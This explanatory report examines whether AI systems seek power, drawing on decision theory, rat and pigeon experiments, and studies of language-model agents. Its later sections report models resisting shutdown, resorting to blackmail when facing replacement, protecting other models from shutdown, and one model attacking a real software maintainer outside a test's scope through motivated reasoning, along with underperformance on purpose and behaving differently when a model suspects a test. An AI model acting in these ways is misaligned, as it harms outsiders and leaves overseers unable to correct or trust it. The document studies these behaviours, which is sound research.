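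| | Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses the veto, while the one that is hard to please chooses the boost. We therefore have to know something about agents' ends to say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts their choices. Tarsney proves more generally that, under his weak assumptions about desires, no ranking of *all* situations by power can predict what agents will choose.

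The thesis becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. Nearly every agent would find such a chance attractive, unless it can already expect something very good or the attempt would require a large sacrifice. So how worried we should be depends partly on whether AI systems will ever have such a chance. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where many of them are powerful and can resist one another.

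An agent can also have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza whose members are so deferential that they would all go along with whatever anyone suggested, so each has absolute power over the choice of pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

### More power than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes the goal more likely, but that requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even when it guarantees it. Suppose Artie has applied for a job that he will get only if he does nothing. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, but on this view it doesn't promote his getting it, because doing nothing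 can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does.

Sharadin's solution is that actions promote goals only in comparison with particular alternatives. Doing nothing *rather than phoning the department* promotes Artie's goal. This matters for arguments about power because we can usually choose a comparison that makes a claim sound obvious or alarming. Cooking and eating people rather than poison would promote almost any goal Brett has, but this is no reason to fear him unless he is likely to face that choice.

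The same goes for an agent that might acquire an extreme amount of resources:

- *Rather than none at all:* this would promote almost any goal. It is dangerous only if the agent has no other choice, and people could make sure that it has one by giving it a moderate amount.
- *Rather than a moderate amount:* an agent with this reason would be dangerous. But Sharadin argues that many goals don't provide it. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

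In the example of the agent that could seize a resource, we counted a gain of 0.3 because its chance of X would otherwise be 0.6. If it could also reach 0.9 by buying a similar resource, seizing one would add nothing to its chances.

A million dollars could still make the gum very slightly more secure, say if the price has just gone up, and a very careful agent might always find some further risk to guard against. So extra resources may always make some difference, but a tiny improvement will rarely be worth a large sacrifice. Sharadin suggests that even if agents always have some reason to get more resources, it is probably very weak. Gathering resources can also get in the way. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia only wants to bring you some milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

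### Whether wanting something includes keeping the want

Agents might also seek power to protect their goals. If a robot that wants to deliver parcels lets someone change what it wants, the parcels may never arrive, so Bostrom expected intelligent agents to resist such changes. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality about means doesn't require agents to resist them.

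Suppose the robot stops wanting to deliver parcels at noon and starts wanting to paint the fence. It takes good means to delivering parcels before noon and to painting the fence afterward. They say it never fails to take the means to one of its ends, because by the time parcels go undelivered, delivering them is no longer its goal.

An obvious objection is that the robot may have to decide to change, and would do so while it still wants the parcels delivered. An agent that maximises expected utility by its present goals will decline if it expects the change to stop the deliveries and has no other reason to make it. This objection is strong for agents like Sia, who looks ahead and judges the future by what she wants now. It doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about its next step, since what it will want later doesn't affect that step.

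The argument is about what rationality requires and doesn't predict what agents will do. Keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, so a machine might keep its goals even if dropping them wouldn't be irrational. Defining wanting differently could make it true by definition that agents preserve their goals to some extent. If wanting an outcome means steering toward it reliably over a long time, an agent whose target changed every day never wanted any of its targets. But an agent could meet that definition by steering reliably toward one target for a year, and still let its owner change the target at the end.

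### What kind of claim each part is

"Agents that want things seek power" combines claims of different kinds:

| Claim | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Power is useful for an agent's ends | Definition, if "power" means cost-free ability to pursue one's ends |
| Whoever wants X takes any means to X | Definition, on the strict behavioural account of wanting |
| Keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions | Theorem, if the agent acts perfectly, rearranged rewards count equally and the states are the right ones (Turner and colleagues) |
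| A rational agent with random desires favours certainty and further choices, and often keeps its desires | Theorem, if its desires for different outcomes are independent (Gallow) |
| An agent is more likely to choose a situation that adds to the lotteries it can bring about | Theorem, if it maximises expected utility and its desires favour no outcome in advance (Tarsney) |
| A certain resource would help a certain system more than its other options would | Empirical |
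| Training gives AI systems goals that make extreme power worth its cost to them | Empirical |
| A certain system will seek power over people | Empirical |

Nobody can get from the definitions and theorems to the last claim without evidence about the system.

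## Tests that tell what an agent wants from what it can do

A delivery robot that fails to recharge may lack either the ability or the goal, and a model that finishes a long task may have a lasting goal or may just be following its prompt.

Researchers don't always separate what an agent wants from what it can do. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of evaluating agents and describes goal-directed behaviour as an "ability to form, understand, and achieve objectives". A system that fails a task does badly by that standard whether it couldn't do the task or wasn't trying. Arghal and colleagues met this problem in early trials where a language model had to cross a grid partly covered in fog. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model from OpenAI, kept retracing its steps and heading for dead ends it had already seen. The researchers found it hard to tell whether the model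 lacked the skill or the goal, so they switched to grids it could see in full.

Four kinds of change can help to separate the two:

- *Make the outcome worthless.* Cancel the orders while the robot is out, and see whether it still delivers them.
- *Make the means useless.* Power the robot through a cable, and see whether it still drives to the charging station.
- *Change the instruction but not the task.* Leave the yard and the parcels as they are, and tell the robot to bring the parcels back.
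- *Measure the ability separately.* Ask the robot to lift a parcel when it has nothing else to do.

Psychologists worked out the first two with rats.

### Rats that stop pressing a lever

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then made the experimental group dislike the food it had worked for and the control group dislike the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that Adams and Dickinson did this with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. When the rats were later given the lever, which no longer produced anything, the experimental group pressed it less than the control group.

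Both groups could press the lever equally well, so a difference in ability doesn't explain the result. Feeling ill doesn't explain it either, since the control rats had also come to dislike a food, and the two aversions were about equally strong in a later check. No food came during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing gets this food and that this food is nasty.

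A rat that pressed out of habit would have kept pressing. Rats do this after much longer training, even for a food they would refuse if offered it. So a movement can at first depend on what a rat wants and later become a habit, and we can't see the difference until the food loses its value.

The second test leaves the food as attractive as before and changes whether pressing helps. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how much an action helps:

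ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 50% of the minutes when it presses and 10% of the minutes when it doesn't. Then ΔP, the difference between the two rates, is 0.4. If the experimenter adds free pellets until the rat also gets one in 50% of the minutes without a press, ΔP is 0. Pressing is followed by a pellet as often as before, but it no longer makes a pellet more likely. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals typically respond less after a change like this.

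The two tests match the two parts of Dickinson's 2016 definition of goal-directed action, quoted in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science's *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*. On this definition, an action is goal-directed if it comes from representations of what the action causes and of how valuable the outcome is now. The test that changes ΔP checks for the first representation, and the test that spoils the food checks for the second.

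An animal can pass one test and do badly on the other. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes rats given the drug MK-801. They still responded less when the reward lost its value, but they were less sensitive to whether responding helped them get it. They may simply have been drawn to things they associated with food. That attraction also weakens when the food becomes less appealing, and it doesn't require the rat to know what its actions cause. So if a system stops doing something when we make the outcome worthless, we can't be sure it was taking a means to an end.

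### When the means outlasts the end

Balleine and colleagues tested means further from the reward. Thirsty rats learned to take two steps to get a drink, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In one session the drink was sugar water. Half the rats got an injection of lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the rest got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no reward on offer, the rats injected immediately did the second step less often than the others, but did the first step just as often.

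In another experiment, all the rats had the injection straight away. Half of them then tasted the sugar water again, and the others drank plain water. Only the rats that had retasted the sugar water cut back on the first step.

So the rats kept taking the step further from the reward after the reward had lost its value, until they found out directly that they no longer liked it. Power is usually many steps away from whatever an agent wants. If AI systems are like these rats, one might keep acquiring access for a while after access had stopped serving any of its goals, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it wanted access for its own sake. The finding may not carry over to AI systems, but it would be worth checking.

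### What a failed test means

If an animal's behaviour doesn't change, the behaviour may not be goal-directed, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives an example. Switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how hard they work for sugar water only if they have had the relevant food and drink while thirsty before. An experimenter who didn't know this would expect thirst to make the rats want sugar water more and, seeing no change, would conclude that they weren't working for the sugar water at all. Likewise, a robot that goes on delivering cancelled orders may not have understood the cancellation.

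One precaution is to check separately that the change worked. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes an experiment in which rats could eat as much as they liked of one food before the test. Afterwards, the researchers offered them both foods to see whether they had lost their appetite for the first one. With a language model, we could ask which orders are still open before drawing any conclusion from what it does.

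Heyes and Dickinson were just as worried about people who explain away every failed test. They describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. Then the experimenters changed the rules so that a peck cancelled the food. The pigeon stopped pecking because food no longer followed the signal. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

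The pigeon still got food some of the time, but it got it when it didn't peck, and this success started it pecking again. So the food doesn't show that the pigeon believed pecking worked. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that we can tell goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour only in situations where the usual connections no longer hold. In an animal's normal surroundings, evolution has already made its automatic reactions look sensible. Training may do the same for AI systems in situations like those they were trained on.

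A test that works for one kind of agent may not work for another. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure and notes that researchers have found it hard to reproduce in people the shift from goal-directed action to habit seen in rats. Such tests may carry over even less well to language models, which differ from rats far more than people do.

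### Changing the instruction

A language model's instructions are the easiest thing to change. If we give the model a new goal and its behaviour changes to match, its earlier success probably came from following the prompt. If it keeps pursuing the old goal, something other than the current prompt is guiding it.

What drives an agent's behavior need not be a lasting want. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal in their standing instructions, then pushed them toward competing objectives. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. The drift accompanied a growing tendency to match patterns as the text got longer, which seems more like the habits of an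 overtrained rat than a hidden goal.

Changing an agent's instructions can reveal a goal that competes openly with them, but not a goal that gives the agent a reason to follow them for now.

### Ability on its own, and ability in use

The fourth change deals with failure. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Measuring this requires knowing how well the model would do if it used everything it had.

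They used a simulated set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of about 10%, so it needs several readings to get a good estimate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, with nothing else to do, and record its errors. Repeat this many times.
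2. Simulate a model that makes errors of this size on every block and then stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is the predicted performance.
3. Give the real model the whole task and record its actual performance.
4. Work out how tall a tower of two randomly chosen blocks would be.

The score is then

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

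A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, 0 if it does the same as chance, and below 0 if it does worse than chance. Allowing negative scores avoids one of the oddities of maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose there are four blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17 cm. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Predicted from its measuring | Actual tower | Score |
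|---|---|---|---|
| Careful measurer, careless builder | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 |
| Poor measurer who does its best | 15.9 cm | 15.9 cm | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 |

The first model builds the taller tower but gets the lower score, because it could have done better.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three harder ones in March and April 2025. In one of the harder tasks, the model has to stack the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Meanwhile, 20% of its actions go wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and they may have reached it, given the margin of error.

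The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

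The length of the text the models were working with doesn't fully explain why they fell short. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its predicted performance.

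The method assumes the model can see how the subtasks fit together. If it can't, a low score shows poor planning rather than a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood how the subtasks fit together, although some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement they thought of might not be the best.

A low score also applies only to the goal in the prompt. A model may stop measuring because its developers trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly. It would then be like the person who craves a mango but doesn't feel like going to the shop.

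*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, objects that the test is already too easy, since the best two models score over 95% and even GPT-4 gets over 70%. It suggests that an unexpectedly low score could still be a sign that a model is underperforming on purpose. This works only if the model doesn't also hold back on the subtasks. For example, if the careful measurer in the table had also been careless in step 1, its predicted tower would have been 16.2 cm and its score a perfect 1.

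### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model would still pursue a means that they had made useless. They used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The model receives a grid as text, with symbols for the walls, its own position and a goal square, and chooses one move at a time. They prompted it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance, so it doesn't seem to rely on quirks of the layout.

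They then added a key to the grid in three different ways, with about 100 runs of each:

| Grid | What the key is good for | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | The model can't reach the goal without it | Took the key and reached the goal every time |
| There is no door | Nothing | Took the key in 17% of runs, and reached the goal in 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, with a key on one | Nothing, but taking it costs no extra steps | Took the key in 67.3% of runs |

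On the first grid, the model took the key every time, but those runs can't tell us whether it wanted to reach the goal and took the key as a means or was simply drawn to keys. Removing the door is like giving the rats free pellets. The model then took the key much less often, which suggests that it had mostly taken the key because it needed to open the door. It still took the key sometimes, though, so the key's usefulness can't be the whole explanation.

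On the grid without a door, only about 3% of the model's moves fell short of the best available, and 75% of those went toward the key. The significance of that 75% depends on how many of the possible wrong moves led toward the key. If half of them did, random mistakes would have gone toward it half the time.

On the grid with two routes, the model reached the goal 71.4% of the time with the key present and 75.5% of the time on an otherwise identical grid without it. With about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance. But the model's paths overlapped only partly between the two versions, so the key seemed to affect where it went.

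The model could see the entire grid, so it had no need to take a useless key in case a door appeared later. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes outweighed the instruction. Alternatively, the model may have been misled by the prompt for these grids, which explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must have the key before it can open a door. Leaving out that passage, or replacing the key with an unfamiliar symbol, might help decide between these explanations.

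On either explanation, we would go wrong if we inferred the model's end from the means it took. There was no door, but someone who saw the model pick up the key might conclude that it wanted something behind one. Similarly, a software agent that acquires administrator access its task doesn't require may have a plan for that access, or it may seek access whether or not it helps because access often went along with success in training. The second possibility is only partly reassuring, since the agent would still have the access.

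The program that collected keys and ignored chests is an older case of the same kind, described by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022. They had rewarded it for opening chests in mazes with more chests than keys, where every key was worth having. It failed when they moved it to mazes with more keys than chests. They called this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. An agent that had lost its abilities would have got stuck or wandered around, but this one was very good at finding keys.

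That agent got its goal from rewards, while GPT-OSS-20B got its goal from a prompt. In both cases, the key had been useful in situations where nobody could tell wanting keys from wanting what keys open. Even the new mazes don't show whether the earlier agent wanted keys or had something more like the pigeon's attraction to the signal. To find out, we could put the keys behind an unfamiliar obstacle and see whether the agent looked for a way round.

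### Reading the model's map

A model that walks in the wrong direction may be wrong about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues tried to check this in GPT-OSS-20B using *probes*, small programs that predict something about a model's situation from its internal activity. Their probes were trained to predict what was in each square of the grid.

The better type of probe got about 70% of the squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids. It was much worse at finding walls. A simpler probe got only 39% of the squares right on grids where the better one got 76%.

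Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered map. They take this to mean that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a sensible way to separate a false belief from a missing want, but the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The real grid predicts the model's moves with about 87% accuracy, which is better than the recovered map does. There are only four possible moves, and more than one may be best, so an incorrect map will sometimes make a mistake look right by chance. The probe also makes errors. When a move looked wrong on the recovered map, it was usually right on the real grid.

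Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about the grid but before it had answered, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe's accuracy was only 41.5%, but it was better at predicting sequences of five moves or more than it was afterward. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. So the model seems to contain some trace of a plan before it acts, which nobody could have learned from its moves alone.

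A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, researchers can copy activity from a run with a different grid into the current run and see whether the model's move changes. When Arghal and colleagues did this one layer at a time, the move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. It did change when they replaced the activity at every layer at once. The information that guides the model's moves is therefore probably spread across many layers, and we don't yet know whether the model acts on the information the probes find.

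Researchers who use probes also have to define wanting. Finding out where the model represents the goal square tells us about a belief. A probe for the want itself would need examples already labelled as wanting or not wanting, and those labels would have to come from one of the accounts of wanting. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it really stores and maintains a goal or only appears to. Such a test would help show that a stored state guides behaviour, but a strict hedonist about desire would still ask whether the system felt anything.

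### Whether there is anything to measure

All these tests depend on how someone describes the goal, which is one reason Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this can be objective. For example, if a mouse likes cheese with olives but won't touch cheese on its own, it's unclear whether the mouse wants cheese.

Wants are harder to tell from abilities when several agents interact. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese and one turns away. The other now faces the same problem we do, because it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. To model this properly, we would have to represent each mouse reasoning about the other's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

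Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect looking inside the agent to help either. Two systems can realise the same goal in completely different ways. A goal can also depend partly on the surroundings, as when a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow has no representation of cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, though they admit that their choice of program may partly explain the result. The experiment also tested only stored weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues read a model's activity while it was working on a task, so the result doesn't show that reading activity can't work.

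The best reply is to test one contrast at a time instead of looking for a single measure of how much an agent wants something. To find out whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese or any cheese, we can swap the pieces. Adams and Dickinson had to decide which two foods to compare, and somebody else might have chosen differently, but it is still a fact that one group of rats pressed the lever less than the other.

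Rajcic and Søgaard might accept much of this. They are open to treating such measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch many agents interact in realistic simulations, but they acknowledge that people will use AI systems in new ways that today's simulations leave out. We would also still have to interpret what the agents did in the simulations.

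To investigate power-seeking, we can test whether an agent still acquires access when its task doesn't need it, when the user has cancelled the task, or when a new instruction conflicts with the old one. We can run these tests without deciding exactly how to describe the agent's goal, although no set of tests can cover every situation.

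## What power-seeking behaviour in current AI systems shows about their goals

The experiments with rats and keys were informative because the researchers changed one thing at a time. Most reports of AI systems seeking power begin differently. A model resists a shutdown or takes access that nobody gave it, and people ask afterwards what it wanted. Several explanations usually fit:

- *A lasting want.* The model wants to keep running, or to have power, whatever its task is.
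- *A want supplied by the prompt.* It wants to finish the task someone gave it, and staying on is a means to that.
- *A misread instruction.* It takes itself to be doing what the user asked.
- *A belief that the situation is a test.* It thinks nothing real is at stake, or that getting past the obstacle is the puzzle.
- *Imitation.* It learned from text in which people and machines act this way.

More than one of these can be true. For example, a model might want to finish its task and also suspect that the shutdown is part of the puzzle.

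### Models that resisted being switched off

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did so often, and sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the company's own model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

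| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, and news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

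The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including a quick attempt to save some work, so the 93% failure rate in the first version wasn't all sabotage. In the last three versions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, complied every time, in 500 runs each.

The last version is the most informative. Once a model has handed in its answers, wanting to finish the task no longer gives it a reason to resist, but wanting to keep running would give it as much reason as before. So the result counts heavily against a strong, lasting want to keep running, at least in this setting. It doesn't exclude a rare or weak one. If Gemini resisted in 0.3% of runs, about one in twenty sets of 1,000 runs would still show no resistance. Google DeepMind accepts that the model could have a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override.

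It is less clear that the model misread its instructions, which is what the title suggests. A warning that it *must* comply isn't very ambiguous, yet the model still didn't comply immediately in 16% of runs. One commenter on the post thought Gemini had worked out that a shutdown would get in the way of its task, but that Gemini didn't find this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. Results from the clearer prompt can't distinguish between these explanations, because the prompt both tells the model what the user meant and gives it a stronger reason to comply. It would help to stop at the same point and ask a separate copy of the model what the user wants. If that copy answered correctly while others kept resisting, misreading would be a poor explanation.

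Gemini may also have resisted partly because it suspected a test. When it didn't comply, it often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. It did so in 33% of these runs without the warning and 89% with it. But these figures leave out the runs where it complied. If Gemini was just as suspicious in those, its suspicion doesn't explain why it sometimes resisted.

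Palisade had meanwhile published its own follow-up, which found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than its own. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually mean to carry more weight than a user's. We would not expect that result from models that wanted to survive, or from models that weighed their instructions carefully. The two teams disagree more about how far good wording can remove the resistance than about its cause, since Palisade's title also attributes it to the unfinished task.

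Readers of the reanalysis disagreed about how reassuring it would be if the want came from the prompt. One commenter argued that if a model worked out anew each session that staying on would help, the danger would be about the same as if it had always wanted to stay on. Another replied that if we can choose a model's goal in each session, we can also add a rule that puts shutdown first, which would make the problem much easier. The first commenter doubted that such rules would keep working, because nobody can list every harmful means in advance.

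In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers. In one version, the models had no explicit goal, and a fictional company was about to replace them with a better model that had the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail, which an unfinished task explains less convincingly here. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the setup.

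### Lessons from talking apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, think research of this kind has repeated some old mistakes. Their 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp* compares studies of *scheming*, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language.

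The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people concluded that she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. When Herbert Terrace's team studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, they found that many of his signs repeated what his teacher had just signed.

The same doubts apply to a striking transcript from a language model. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on anecdotes, are too quick to attribute human traits to models, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. They ask for hypotheses that a result could refute, and for control conditions that differ only in giving the model no reason to scheme. The shutdown after Gemini had handed in its answers is a good example. If the model had resisted just as often then, the unfinished task couldn't have been the reason.

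Nim's case is a warning about imitation, and language models learn by imitating text. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of *other* models. A model that only wants to finish its own task has no obvious reason to do this. The models may have been reproducing a pattern in human writing, where people protect those they love and sometimes strangers. The researchers also suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

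These two suggestions can both be right, because a tendency learned by imitation can still be a want. Children pick up many of their wants by copying other people. As with the agent that collected keys, testing a model with an unfamiliar obstacle could help to show whether it has come to want the outcome or is only repeating a script.

### What a few words in the prompt can do

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) measured how far a prompt can shift what models write about means such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring and self-copying. The study gave 76 written scenarios about such means to several versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. Each prompt ended by either urging the model to finish its objective without interruption and preserve its ability to act, or telling it to be transparent and accept being overruled. A different model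 then labelled the answers.

For the larger version trained to follow instructions, 81.69% of answers were labelled as instrumental convergence with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. A strong want that didn't depend on the prompt wouldn't produce such a difference. In the larger version without this training, the share fell only from 60% to about 25%, presumably because that version is worse at following instructions of any kind.

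There was no neutral prompt for comparison, so we can't tell what the models would have written without a push in either direction. The first ending is also close to an instruction to produce the behaviour the label describes. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 12.68% to 19.72% in the larger instruction-trained version. With the second ending, this version did slightly better than the smaller one, but only by about one answer, and Hoscilowicz advises against reading anything into gaps that small.

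The study deliberately draws no conclusion about what any model wants. It uses "shutdown avoidance" as a name for outputs that a scoring rule groups together, and Hoscilowicz points out that incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same outputs. This caution is especially sensible for written answers, because a model can describe an escape plan without having any tendency to carry it out, just as a novelist can describe one without wishing to escape.

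### An attack that went outside a test

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a deceptive attack on a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed and did no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

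The testers had turned internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to the news site Cyber Daily, they had misconfigured the task so that it had no apparent solution, and hadn't realised they needed to prohibit such conduct explicitly. The model was pursuing a goal from its prompt and had written that the people it was targeting were simulated, which suggests that it attacked because it thought nobody real was involved.

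Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation at the institute. They went back to a point just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding evidence, and in some cases plain statements, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulated environment, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

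After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking at the same rate. Even with 16 edits, it continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 runs out of 25. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have lowered the attack rate. The model could also say what was out of scope and attacked anyway, which is evidence against a misunderstanding about scope. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, although for some of them the gap between answers and behaviour depended on how the question was worded.

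A mistaken belief could still explain the attack. The model may have taken the new information into account when answering a question but not when working on its task. It might also have suspected that the replay was simulated, which it was. But a mistaken belief is less convincing as the source of the attack given how models argued about whether the maintainer was real. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all those they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI from signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 used these invalid arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones.

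Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motivation was probably to complete the assigned task. If they are right, it is harder to separate beliefs from wants in the usual way. We said that Sam ate a spoonful of wasabi because she falsely believed it was avocado. Mythos 5 may instead have formed its false belief because it was already set on a plan that the belief would excuse.

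The section telling the model not to attack had a strong effect, which suggests that the model's goal came mostly from its prompt. But training may have given it a lasting tendency to finish whatever task it has, even when someone would prefer it to give up. Such a tendency would fall between the two senses of "want" that Christiano distinguished, because a user could give the model a different task but still find it hard to make it stop. These results can be explained without assuming that the model wants power itself.

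### Two models that never attacked

The same team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each one attempted an attack on an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they held back when they did:

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
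| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so its score reflects its ability more than its willingness. The result might be different with an easier target or a more capable successor with the same tendencies. The two later OpenAI models in the table attacked more often.

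Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right sort of reason. But it and other recent Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that they were in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising the test.

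A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse or better as a result. It may see no harm in attacking a target it thinks is simulated, but if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% figure may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

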